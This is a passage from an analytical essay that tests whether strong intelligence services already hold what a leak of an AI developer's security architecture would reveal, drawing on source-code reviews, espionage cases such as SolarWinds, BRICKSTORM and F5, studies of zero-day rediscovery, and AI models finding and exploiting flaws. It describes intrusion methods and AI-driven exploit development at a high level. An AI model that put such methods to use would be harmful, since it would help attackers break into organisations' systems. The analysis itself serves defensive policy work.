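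HPE replied that the review took place at its own research centre outside Russia, under close supervision, and that no code left the premises. It had allowed such reviews for years and said they in no way compromised its products. These precautions protect against copying, but the security experts who criticised the review were worried about what the reviewers could learn. A reviewer can remember a flaw, or a weak part of the design, without taking any code away. HPE also said that the Russians had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" but declined to give details, which leaves open whether they found ordinary programming errors. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that they had found vulnerabilities in half of the Russian and foreign software they reviewed.

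Critics disagreed mainly about how much reading the code helps an attacker. Allen Pomeroy, who used to help customers build defences with ArcSight, thought a flaw in it could prevent the military from noticing an attack. Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that attackers would first have to get past firewalls and other protections. Echelon also could not learn from ArcSight's source code how the Pentagon had set the program up, such as which patterns triggered an alert on a particular network. Those settings are part of the customer's security architecture, and HPE's agreement with the Russians concerned only the product.

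None of the people Reuters interviewed knew of an attack that the reviews had made possible. This is only modestly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would try to hide where it had learned of a flaw. But there is also no public case to support the claim that such reviews have helped Russian attackers.

Some vendors considered the risk large enough to give up sales. In early 2016 Symantec, which had lost source code to thieves ten years earlier, began refusing, worldwide, the reviews that governments require for entry to their markets. A spokeswoman said that one of the reviewing laboratories had not been independent enough of the Russian state, and that Symantec valued uncompromised products more than a larger share of the Russian market. The company could no longer get approval to sell some of its business products in Russia. McAfee stopped the reviews in 2017, after separating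 from Intel. McAfee attributed the change to the new processes it had defined as an independent company and said there was no evidence of a security problem, according to Reuters' *McAfee's Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017). Micro Focus, which bought ArcSight in 2017, restricted reviews by "high-risk" governments and required its chief executive's approval for them.

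Symantec's refusal makes most sense if its managers believed that Russia did not already have the code, or would learn more from an official review than from whatever it had. They could have been wrong, and customers might have welcomed the policy whatever its effect on security. But at least one security company with money at stake did not act as though the strongest intelligence services already knew everything. Reuters' *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This* (2017) reports that the White House cyber security coordinator, Rob Joyce, called the security side of the reviews "problematic" but said he was more concerned that foreign competitors would copy the products.

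### What British experts found in Huawei's code

Russian and Chinese reviewers publish little about what they find. Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, gives a better idea of what a state's experts can learn when a vendor lets them study its code for years. Huawei owns the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which examines products for British networks under the direction of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An oversight board reports on the evaluation centre's work every year.

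The centre found many flaws. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's description of "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security competence. The board attributed the flaws to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state and, as the South China Morning Post reported, thought "a range of actors" could exploit them. The following year's report, as described in ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, recorded a significant rise in vulnerabilities since 2018. One was nationally significant, and Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it. HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) credited Huawei with progress on earlier problems but saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

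The rise may partly reflect better searching, but a standing team with official access was still finding new flaws after many years. This supports the earlier objection to premise 3, that a service can have code for years and still miss flaws in it.

The centre also had trouble establishing that the code it read was the code in use. A compiler can turn the same source code into slightly different programs if its version or settings change. To check a product, the reviewers need to compile the source themselves and get exactly the program that the vendor has installed. This match, called binary equivalence, depends on repeatable builds, which produce an identical program every time. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the British authorities' aim that the centre should be able to show this match routinely for equipment in British networks,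 which it could not yet do. The 2021 report noted progress, but the difficulty shows that a government can hold a vendor's source code and still be unsure what the vendor's customers are running.

This would hinder an attacker less. The British experts had to judge whether whole products were safe, and in 2019 the board could still offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can test it on a purchased machine without matching every file. The centre's difficulties are therefore stronger evidence that a product is hard to vouch for than that it is hard to break into.

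### Products and the vendor's own defences

Vendors agree to these reviews because governments are customers. Paller said that companies wanting to do business in Russia "don't really have any choice", and state contracts brought Microsoft about a tenth of its Russian revenue in 2010. A buyer can reasonably ask to see the software it will install on its own computers, but it has no comparable reason to ask how the vendor sets up its network, which staff can reach the most valuable files, or what sets off an alarm. None of the arrangements described here gave a government that information.

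The closest approach is a part of Microsoft's programme that provides confidential documents instead of source code. Microsoft's *Technical Data* describes it as a way for agencies to judge whether products and services, including cloud services, are trustworthy. A cloud service runs on the vendor's own machines, so documents about its security may describe some of the vendor's own defences. Microsoft still decides what to hand over, and has good reason to leave out details that would help an intruder.

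Lawful access therefore supports premise 1 for widely sold software, and premise 2 for certain governments, products and years. It gives almost no support to step 5, which concerns an AI developer's security architecture. An adversary that knows this architecture before any leak will have learned it without the developer's consent, unless a regulator demands the details and a foreign intelligence service obtains them from the regulator.

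## Source code taken by espionage and by insiders

An intelligence service that cannot read a company's material under an agreement can break into the company's network or buy the material from an employee. Attackers have done both at well-defended technology companies, which largely proves premise 1, that top-tier attackers can get such material. These cases give less support to premise 2, that the attackers already have a complete and recent copy, because the intruders often took only part of the code, and one group came back for more three years later.

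### Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare

In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December, in which intruders stole some of its intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, and later reported that the intruders had gone after the systems where victims stored source code, which had few protections against someone already inside the network. In April 2010 the New York Times reported that the intruders had taken code for Gaia, the program that checked passwords for most of Google's services, in a theft that lasted less than two days.

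Gaia ran on Google's own machines, so its code was closer to a security architecture than the Windows code was, but it was only one program in a very large collection. Google began strengthening its security soon after the theft, so the stolen copy began to go out of date almost immediately.

The 2020 intrusion at Microsoft was part of a campaign that US officials attributed to Russia. The attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. Microsoft found that they first opened a file in one of its code repositories (where programmers store their files) in late November. It noticed the attackers in December and cut off their access by securing the affected accounts, but they kept trying to get back in until early January 2021.

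Microsoft's final report said that the intruders did not access the vast majority of its code, or all the repositories for any single product. In nearly every repository they entered, they viewed only a few files found by searching. They downloaded small parts of the code for the cloud service Azure (including some security and identity components), the device-management service Intune and the email server Exchange. Their search terms suggested that they were mainly looking for secrets left in the code. Microsoft checked current and older versions of the repositories and found no working production credentials.

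Russian authorities could already read some Microsoft code legally, but Microsoft did not name any of these three products when it extended the Russian agreement in 2010. The theft is therefore consistent with an intelligence service filling gaps in the code it had.

The wider campaign also shows how far apart premises 1 and 2 can be. According to the security company Duo, about 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded the malicious update. By February 2021 investigators knew that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and at least 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 per cent of those customers. Duo cautioned that the true number could be far higher. Even so, the attackers probably never explored thousands of the networks they could have entered.

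In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by a Russian state group that it calls Midnight Blizzard and also blames for the SolarWinds campaign. The group had entered through an old test account in late November 2023 and read the email of senior managers and security staff. Microsoft said the intruders were at first trying to find out what it knew about them. In March it added that they had used information from the emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems, but it did not name the products. The group would have had little reason to go back for Microsoft's code if it already had a complete, recent copy.

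In November 2023, attackers probably hired by a state also broke into Cloudflare, which runs a global network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Communications of the ACM reports that they used stolen credentials to look at 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and downloaded 76. That was only about 0.6 per cent of the total, but it included repositories on backups and on how Cloudflare configured and managed its global network, and some contained encrypted secrets. Of these thefts, this one comes closest to the loss of a security architecture, and the attackers seem to have picked out the parts that described it. Cloudflare then replaced the secrets it found in the code and dealt with the weaknesses.

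### The BRICKSTORM campaign

More recent intruders have stayed much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions at American law firms, software providers and technology companies that went undetected for 393 days on average. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had investigated them since March 2025. They attribute the campaign to a group they call UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. The group's main backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return unnoticed, is called BRICKSTORM.

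The group managed this by putting its backdoor where defenders rarely look, on network appliances, which usually cannot run the security software that protects ordinary computers. It probably used malware on these appliances to capture passwords, and then moved on to the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. In at least two cases it copied entire virtual servers, including some that stored passwords. It read the files on the copies without switching them on, so their security software never ran. In several cases it then logged in to the victim's internal code store with a legitimate account and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP archives.

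In some cases the group also read the mailboxes of developers and system administrators. An administrator's email may explain why the company arranged its defences as it did and which problems it has put off, so someone who steals both code and email could learn more about a security architecture than any leak of code would reveal.

Yoder and colleagues think the stolen data may help the group develop zero-days. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal told The Record that the group's access lets it discover zero-days in business technology and reach the customers of the software providers it has breached. Tech Observer quotes a firmer statement that the investigators believe the thieves are analysing the stolen code for flaws. Mandiant is well placed to judge, but neither article identifies a zero-day that came from stolen code.

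Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, also at Mandiant and Google, found that a group overlapping with UNC5221 had exploited a zero-day in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. Nobody has reported a theft of Dell's code in connection with the attacks. The attackers may have stolen the code without anyone noticing or found the flaw without it.

### F5 and what happened afterwards

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that manage and protect traffic to large organisations' applications, often at the edge of their networks. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025), F5 discovered on 9 August 2025 that intruders had entered its systems. The company disclosed the breach publicly on 15 October. RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code* says that the US Department of Justice requested the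 delay, and that 48 of the 50 largest American companies use BIG-IP.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that intruders with links to China had been in F5's network for at least 12 months. They took portions of the BIG-IP source code, details of 44 flaws that F5 was still working on, and configuration details for a limited number of customers, which exposed part of those customers' security architecture.

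A week after the disclosure, F5's security chief said in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had seen no sign that anyone had published the stolen material or exploited the flaws. Two outside security firms had also found no evidence that the intruders altered F5's code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was more worried, telling federal agencies in a directive quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen code and flaw details gave the attacker "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software".

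About a month after the disclosure, researchers interviewed for CyberScoop's *What's left to worry (and not worry) about in the F5 breach* were more worried about the code, which could yield new zero-days for years, than about the 44 flaws. They noted that most of the serious flaws could only make a system stop working, and that many were hard to reach from outside.

Their assessment of the flaws was too optimistic. One flaw that F5 had announced and repaired on the day of the disclosure affected Access Policy Manager, the part of BIG-IP that controls who can reach an organisation's applications. F5 at first believed that attackers could use the flaw only to disrupt the service. In March 2026, when attackers were already exploiting it, F5 learned that it let them run their own programs on the device without logging in, and raised its severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10.

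Beazley Security (2026), the security arm of an insurer, concluded that attackers appeared to have used the stolen data to build the exploit. The timing fits, but F5 published the fix in October 2025, and anyone could then have built the exploit by comparing the program before and after the fix to see what changed. If exploitation began before October, the thieves are the most likely culprits, but F5 did not say when it began.

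F5 found that the attackers had tampered with the tool that checks whether a BIG-IP system is intact. They changed only the copy of the system then in use, so the change disappeared when a customer upgraded to the other copy. Help Net Security's *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (2026) describes the security company Sophos's later analysis of related malware, which an installer could carry through such upgrades. This malware hid its remote-control script in the memory of the device's web server and left the files on disk unchanged. Its makers clearly knew BIG-IP well, but they could have learned this from stolen code or from studying a device they had bought.

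In September 2026 F5 patched another serious flaw in the same part of BIG-IP, and this time attackers had been exploiting it before a patch existed. SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM* calls the attackers unknown. The researchers had feared that the theft would lead to attacks like these, but no public evidence connects these attacks to it.

The thieves had long and valuable access, but F5 says they took only portions of the code. F5 then shut them out and has been changing the product since. A leak of the full, current BIG-IP code would therefore still give them material they are not known to have.

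### An insider who sold exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days and builds exploits for the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* used details revealed in court to identify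 the broker as Operation Zero.

The journalist Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* that the court later ordered Williams to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million. Zetter also describes how Williams avoided suspicion. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools, and Williams himself oversaw the company's inquiry. Trenchant dismissed one of his subordinates, and Williams went on stealing and selling its tools.

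The case is strong evidence for premise 1. Trenchant's business depends on secrecy, but one trusted manager got past its defences for three years with none of the resources of an OC5 operation. The case is weaker evidence for premise 2. Prosecutors proved that Williams sold the tools to a broker, but his lawyer told the court they had no evidence that he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to the Russian government. The US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk, which doesn't name the user. Williams also sold only eight components, although he had access to all of Trenchant's products, and he said he chose the ones least likely to cause harm.

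The contracts would have paid Williams about $4 million and included further payments for technical support. A broker would be unlikely to agree to this if it thought its best customers already had the tools.

Stolen tools can also reach weaker attackers without being published. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. In February a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not tell how the kit moved between them, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

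*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. The report suggests that Coruna got out through Williams's sales, but that is speculation. Premise 4, that weaker attackers lack the material until it becomes public, failed for this kit within about a year, however it got out. A finished exploit probably spreads more easily than source code or a security design, because a criminal can use it without studying it.

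### What the public record leaves out

These cases are a minimum. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study thought that most operations at the top of its scale never become public. Companies also do not always report thefts of source code, so these thefts are probably more common and more serious than the evidence suggests, according to Communications of the ACM. Symantec did not disclose the theft of its code for about six years.

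Victims sometimes cannot find out what happened. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had been inside for longer than the company kept its activity logs, so investigators could not establish how they had got in. In several cases the intruders had removed their backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. F5 said that it knew of no exploitation of undisclosed flaws, but added that this was based on "available logs". A company's statement that it has no evidence of a theft therefore means little if its logs don't go back as far as the intrusion might have.

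Hidden thefts may also differ from the known ones. The intruders who read Microsoft's source code in 2020 stopped when the company locked them out, which may be why they took little. An intruder whom nobody noticed would have had time to copy everything. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their losses sound limited. The public record may therefore understate both the number of thefts and how much code is usually taken.

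None of this shows that any particular company has had its material stolen. Some thefts must have gone undiscovered, but outsiders can't tell whether there were many victims or few. If silence about a company were treated as a sign that spies had already robbed it, the same claim could be made about every company, and no evidence could count against it.

### What this means for "they already know"

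The probability that a service already has what a leak would reveal, as premise 2 claims, is

P(tried) × P(succeeded, given that it tried) × P(full and current, given that it succeeded).

The known cases suggest that the second factor is high for a top-tier attacker. They are much weaker evidence about the first, because they include only companies that somebody chose to attack, and they give reasons to doubt that the third is high. If the factors were, purely for illustration, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, their product would be about 0.23, even though the service succeeds nine times out of ten when it tries. If the company is one of the service's few highest priorities, the first factor approaches 1 and the product rises to 0.45. A much higher estimate would require evidence that the thieves took nearly everything and kept their access.

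The word "they" could also mean either at least one service or all of them. If four rival services each have a 23 per cent chance of having the material, independently of one another, the chance that at least one has it is about 64 per cent, and the chance that all four have it is about 0.3 per cent. In reality the chances are linked, because a company that attracts one service will often attract the others, and this brings the two figures closer together. But a service that has stolen valuable code has little reason to share it with its rivals, whereas a leak gives it to all of them.

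The general presumption that "they already know" is sound if it means that some strong intelligence service may well have at least part of a prominent company's material. A company planning its defences should assume this, as Microsoft says it does. But the presumption is a poor basis for deciding that a leak would do no harm, which would be true only if every strong adversary that matters already had a full and recent copy.

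The claim that top-tier attackers already know what a leak would reveal needs separate evidence for each target, showing who got in, which repositories they opened, how long they stayed and how much the code has changed since. F5 could fairly say that one country's intelligence service has had portions of the BIG-IP code as it stood in mid-2025, but not that this service has the later code or that other countries' services have any of it.

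## What the material is worth to a strong attacker

A top-tier attacker can hold source code without knowing of any flaw in it, know of a flaw without having a working exploit, and have a working exploit without a reason to use it or a route to the target. Publication can help at each of these stages, contrary to premise 3, which holds that the attacker's existing copy already gives it everything that publication would. Publication can also set the attacker back, because owners tend to fix what they know others have read.

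### From holding code to using it

Anyone can read the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, yet for 27 years it contained an unreported flaw that let an outsider crash machines running it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, which required three oversights to combine: the program checked where a range of data ended but not where it began, one piece of code relied on a situation that looked impossible, and very large numbers could wrap round and make that situation possible. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. Like the Huawei reviews, this suggests that years of access to source code are not enough to find every flaw.

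Once someone knows of a usable flaw, building the exploit is often quick. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 zero-day exploits and the flaws behind them, dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group, called BUSBY in the study. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit, and finished 71 per cent of the exploits within a month.

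About 14 per cent of the entries never got beyond a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack can work in at least one case. Roughly half of these needed some further capability or condition, and for the rest the group already had enough exploits for the same software. One flaw was useless in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out. Old copies of code and old notes about it can therefore become more useful with time.

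AI models have begun to turn flaws into exploits as well. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser. A later model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between turning a flaw into an exploit primitive, a building block such as the ability to write to protected memory, and combining primitives into a complete attack. Mythos Preview could do both, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of the many remotely triggerable flaws it found there.

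A working exploit may still fail on the target. Ablon and Bogart explain that the only true test is to run it there, which is rarely possible beforehand. An exploit that is reliable on a physical machine may behave differently on a virtual one, and a slow network can make it fail. Developers therefore try to learn how the target's network is laid out, how heavily its machines are loaded and what software watches for intruders. A product's source code doesn't contain this information, but a leaked security architecture might contain much of it. A service that already has plenty of exploits could still use such a leak to choose between them and avoid detection.

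### Finding flaws without the source code

Strong attackers do not need source code to find flaws in a program they can buy. They can reverse-engineer the compiled program, or they can fuzz it by feeding it large amounts of malformed or semi-random input and watching for crashes or other unexpected behaviour. Fuzzing can run continuously on a computer, and anyone can download good tools for it.

During the dispute over Russian source-code reviews, several well-known practitioners doubted that source code helps a strong attacker much. In Computerworld's *Is source code inspection a security risk?*, Charlie Miller, a former NSA hacker, said that after 15 years of hunting bugs he found source code "barely advantageous". Peiter Zatko, who used to run cyber security research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought that people find more flaws by studying compiled programs and fuzzing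 them than by reading the source. Steven Bellovin said that even small states can reverse-engineer software. Compiling a program can also remove flaws that appear in its source and introduce flaws that aren't visible there.

According to the same article, source code saves an attacker some work because it contains the programmers' comments and helps the attacker decide which parts of a program look weak. It can also reveal flaws that fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. The flaw appears only if a frame of video contains 65,536 slices, while real videos use a handful. It survived for 16 years, even though people had tested FFmpeg with millions of random files. A reader who noticed that the program stored the slice number in too small a space could have worked out the fatal value. However, FFmpeg's code was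 public all that time, so having the source did not ensure that anyone would notice.

Ablon and Bogart found that flaws in open-source and closed-source programs stayed secret for almost the same length of time. This is only weak support for the practitioners' view. The comparison starts when BUSBY found each flaw, so it doesn't measure how much work it took to find them, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

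AI models have made compiled programs easier to study. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview compiled programs whose makers had removed labels that would help a reader. The model first wrote plausible source code for each program. The researchers then gave it both versions and asked it to look for flaws in the reconstructed code and check them against the original program. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that could shut down servers remotely and others that gave the researchers full control of smartphones.

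Outsiders could not check these results in April 2026 because the vendors had not yet fixed the flaws. Anthropic published only hashes, short fingerprints that will later let readers confirm that the reports existed at the time and have not changed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI models. It did not report how often the model succeeded with the real source and how often with its own reconstruction. There is therefore good evidence that this kind of search no longer requires the source, but not of how much less effective the search is without it. The model began by reconstructing the source, which suggests that having the source still helps.

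Carlini and colleagues expect such models to weaken defences that merely make an attack tedious, because a model can do tedious steps quickly and at large scale. Keeping source code secret is largely a defence of this kind. A leading intelligence service could already pay people to do the tedious work, so premise 3, applied to these services and widely sold software, was close to true before 2026 and is closer now.

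All of this assumes that the attacker has the compiled program. Outsiders have no copy of software that runs only on its owner's machines, as Google's Gaia did, or of the owner's configuration and design documents. A leak of such material is therefore worth far more than the practitioners' remarks about commercial products suggest.

### Whether strong attackers know the same flaws

People who play down leaks often speak as if all intelligence services knew the same things. Ablon and Bogart wanted to test a similar assumption by comparing one side's secret stock of flaws with its adversaries'. If the two were much the same, a government would gain little by keeping its flaws secret. They used BUSBY's collection to represent a sophisticated government's stock, but they could not get data on any adversary, so they used publicly disclosed flaws instead. They acknowledged that treating these as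 similar to an adversary's stock was a weak assumption.

Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching databases and mailing lists for signs that someone else had found it. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76 per cent in a typical year and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. For 127 exploits with good enough records, the average life expectancy was 6.9 years after BUSBY found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

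The yearly figure of 5.76 per cent is a median, and the rate varied a good deal. If the rate were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13 per cent of the stock each year, more than twice the median. So the median is better read as the loss in a typical year than as a long-run average.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reached higher figures with a different method. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that 12.7 per cent of these flaws had been reported by at least two independent parties. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for Android and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL.

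| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a second discovery | An outsider publicly discloses a flaw that BUSBY held in secret | A second party reports a flaw that someone has already reported to the software's makers |
| Sample | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | 2,679 flaws, 2009–2017 |
| Software | About 60 per cent closed-source, mostly Microsoft's | Open-source |
| Found again within about three months | 0.87 per cent | Chrome 9.5 per cent, Android 20.2 per cent |
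| Found again within a year | 5.76 per cent | Chrome 10.2 per cent, Android 21.9 per cent |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of flaw. BUSBY kept flaws it thought worth turning into exploits, whereas people report all sorts of flaws to vendors, including some that are hard to exploit. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay for such reports, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9 per cent of its most serious flaws and 28.1 per cent of those one level below. Less serious flaws may be easier to find. The searchers differ too. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups use different techniques and look for different flaws from people who intend to publish, and flaws found by fuzzing often differ from those found by hand.

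Both studies also miss some discoveries. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, since afterwards there is little reason to send one. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Ablon and Bogart could not count discoveries that adversaries kept secret. However, Herr and colleagues may have counted some discoveries that were not independent, because researchers watch where others are finding flaws and look there too.

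Neither study therefore measures the overlap between two secret stocks. The closest to such a measurement comes from the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that in 2016 and 2017 published hacking tools apparently taken from the NSA. Of five serious flaws in the leak, others had already found one, and its vendor had fixed it. Herr and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this 20 per cent rate, because the sample is small and may not be typical of what the NSA held.

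If overlap is close to these figures, one service's knowledge is a poor guide to another's. Suppose two services each know 100 flaws in the same product, with 20 known to both. If the first service's list were published, the second would learn of 80 flaws it didn't know. This weakens premise 3 even where both services hold the full source code, because each will have found different flaws in it.

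AI models may raise the overlap above the 2017 figures. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of their model to concentrate on a different file, partly to keep the copies from finding the same flaw hundreds of times. Services and the vendor might also find many of the same flaws if they use similar models on the same code. But they could search far more code than before, so the total number of flaws that only one of them knows could still grow.

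### Tools that a rival copied before the leak

One service can learn what another knows by copying its tools, as well as by rediscovery. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used versions of NSA-linked tools in March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published the originals. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely built its versions from traces of an attack it had observed. In 2021 the security company Check Point reported that another Chinese group, APT31, had used a tool named Jian since at least 2015. Check Point judged that the group had made Jian in 2014 by copying an NSA-linked exploit, which became public only in the 2017 leak.

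These are among the best documented cases in which a strong attacker already had what a leak later revealed. They also show why the figures for independent discovery underestimate shared knowledge. An intelligence service that uses an exploit risks giving it to the target, and neither Chinese group had to find the flaw on its own.

A rival that copies tools in this way gets only what it happens to see. Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had used the NSA-linked hackers' framework for running their tools, and concluded that the group had probably obtained only a few of the tools. The 2017 publication therefore still gave Chinese services the ones they lacked, and gave other countries' services the whole set. Copying is also less likely to reveal a security architecture, because a company can keep the plans for its defences on its own computers, whereas an exploit has to leave its owner's computers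 to be useful.

### What a strong attacker gains and loses

A service that lacks the material gains most from its publication. It no longer needs to steal a copy, which would take time and might alert the target. It can study the material for as long as it likes, without the monitored portals and supervised rooms of the review programmes, and without the owner knowing. In the earlier illustration, each of four rival services had a 23 per cent chance of holding a full and current copy, so on average about three of the four would not have one.

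If a service already has a full and current copy, publication mainly fills small gaps and adds other people's analysis. But the service may lose flaws it was keeping for later use, because new readers may report them or the vendor may search its code again, knowing that attackers have it. Exclusive knowledge mattered to BUSBY's researchers, who themselves disclosed about 4 per cent of the flaws in the sample, in some cases because they realised that someone else was about to find them.

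A vendor can also break an exploit without knowing it exists. About 10 per cent of BUSBY's exploits stopped working on current versions because the vendor had revised the code for other reasons. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart in interviews that such changes ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. A vendor that rewrites large parts of a product after a leak could therefore break much of a service's stock, including exploits for flaws that no reader of the leaked code noticed.

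AI models may speed up these repairs. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. But in April 2026, the code's owners had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the possible flaws the model had found.

A patch also gives attackers information, because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those it tried. Many organisations take months to install a patch, so a service can keep using a flaw against them after more careful targets have fixed it.

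A leak could therefore leave a service that already had the material worse off overall. This is most likely for product code, where one repair by the vendor protects every customer who installs it. It is less likely for a security architecture, because only the owner can change it and the changes may take months. Until the owner finishes, the service keeps its advantage, though its rivals now share it.

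### Whether information is what limits an attack

The argument about leaks assumes that lack of knowledge holds back weaker attackers but not the strongest ones. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect AI model weights allows a rough check. It lists 38 methods that could help someone steal the weights, with experts' estimates of how likely a single operation at each level, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest), is to carry out each method. Scores run from 1 for low feasibility to 5 for high. Eight methods score 1 for every level up to OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5.

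Each score combines three things: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to try given the cost and risk. Publishing a security architecture can help an attacker exploit an existing weakness, and it can make the attacker more willing to try, because less of the operation depends on guesswork. It does not create weaknesses or supply people, equipment or money. The 38 methods include armed break-ins, getting an agent hired by the target, and picking up signals that leak from electronic equipment. A floor plan or a list of job titles would help with some of these, but a lone hacker who had both would still lack the agents and equipment.

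A leading service already has much of what such methods require. RAND points out that states reuse the tools and infrastructure they build, so one more attack costs them much less than it would someone starting from nothing. Their highest-priority operations also have teams who can adapt the work to a particular organisation. These teams can reuse an exploit or a listening device, but they have to learn how each new target arranges its defences. Information about the target may therefore be one of the few things a strong attacker still lacks.

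The scores are averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. The scores are also for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security. An attacker would have more to find out about a better defended company, so a leak of its design could matter more than the scores imply. When only states can carry out a method, the leak would help the strongest attackers most, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

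## What weaker attackers gain from publication

Premise 4 is that weaker attackers lack the material before a leak and can use it afterwards. The best measurements of what happens when security information becomes public come from studies of individual software flaws. These measurements apply to leaks only indirectly, because someone who downloads leaked source code still has to find a flaw in it. The exposure of Claude Code in March 2026 is a more direct test, although attackers could already get most of what it revealed.

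### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

At Symantec, Bilge and Dumitras (*Before We Knew It*, 2012) searched for zero-day attacks in records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They started with publicly known flaws, looked up the malicious files that exploited each one, and checked whether anyone had downloaded those files before the flaw was disclosed. An earlier download would mean that somebody was using the flaw while it was still secret.

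"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed. The flaws were disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and 11 of them had not previously been recognised as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the flaws, they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers in that time.

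After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras thought it more likely that the makers of other malware were reusing exploits that had already worked than that attackers had merely repackaged the same files. This roughly fits premise 4, since a few attackers used a flaw sparingly and many more adopted it once they could copy it. But attacks using the other three flaws had already reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers while the flaws were still secret, so weaker attackers do not always have to wait for publication.

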